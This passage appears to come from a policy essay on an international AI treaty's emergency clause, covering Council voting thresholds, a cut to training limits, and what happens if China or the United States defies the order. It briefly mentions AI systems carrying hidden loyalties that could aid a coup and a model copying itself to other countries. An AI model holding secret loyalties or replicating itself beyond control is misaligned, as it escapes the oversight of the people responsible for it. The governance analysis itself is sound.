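The result on day 90 therefore depends on the ordinary procedure. If a permanent technical change takes ten votes and about two months, the supporters can adopt the new limit in time. They would also have a reason to use the ordinary procedure, because prolonging the emergency would be harder. Eight members could avoid the later emergency votes by using the September 2025 draft's quick procedure for technical changes. If the ordinary procedure required unanimity, China could restore the old limit by refusing to agree.

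On the November draft's two-member Council, China's opposition would have ended the cut on day 3. The limits on powers, evidence and reissue would still protect the countries with no vote there.

### What the clause could not stop

No treaty clause could reliably stop a government from citing an AI emergency to censor the press or postpone an election at home. The treaty could state that an emergency declaration gives governments no additional powers under national law, which would deprive a would-be dictator of one excuse. But the country's own courts, legislature and armed forces would have to resist the abuse. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking advanced AI systems for secret loyalties and building them to refuse to help with a coup. Inspectors might help with those checks if someone develops methods reliable enough to find a loyalty that a skilled team has tried to hide.

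The safeguards also don't address a council's failure to act when it should. Each added vote or finding gives a cautious or compromised member another chance to block a justified order. A three-day delay may be acceptable when the order would lower a training limit, but it could be disastrous if a model was already copying itself to other countries.

Defiance by a major power is the hardest case. Suppose the Council approves the cut on day 3 and China keeps training. Inspectors may be able to report it, and other countries could stop selling China chips or services, but chips already in China would keep working. The United States would have to choose between obeying a limit its main rival was ignoring and breaking it too. The equal-application rule makes this worse in one respect, because the order binds the United States whether or not China complies. Excusing one power when the other cheats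 would be fairer, but it would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. The same would be true with the countries reversed.

Careful limits can make governments a little less likely to defy an emergency order. A government gives up less by obeying a narrow order that expires in thirty days than by obeying an open-ended one, and it has a weaker excuse for refusing if independent experts have confirmed the evidence. But if the US or Chinese government believed that a training run would give it a lasting military advantage, the emergency clause would probably not make it stop the run.
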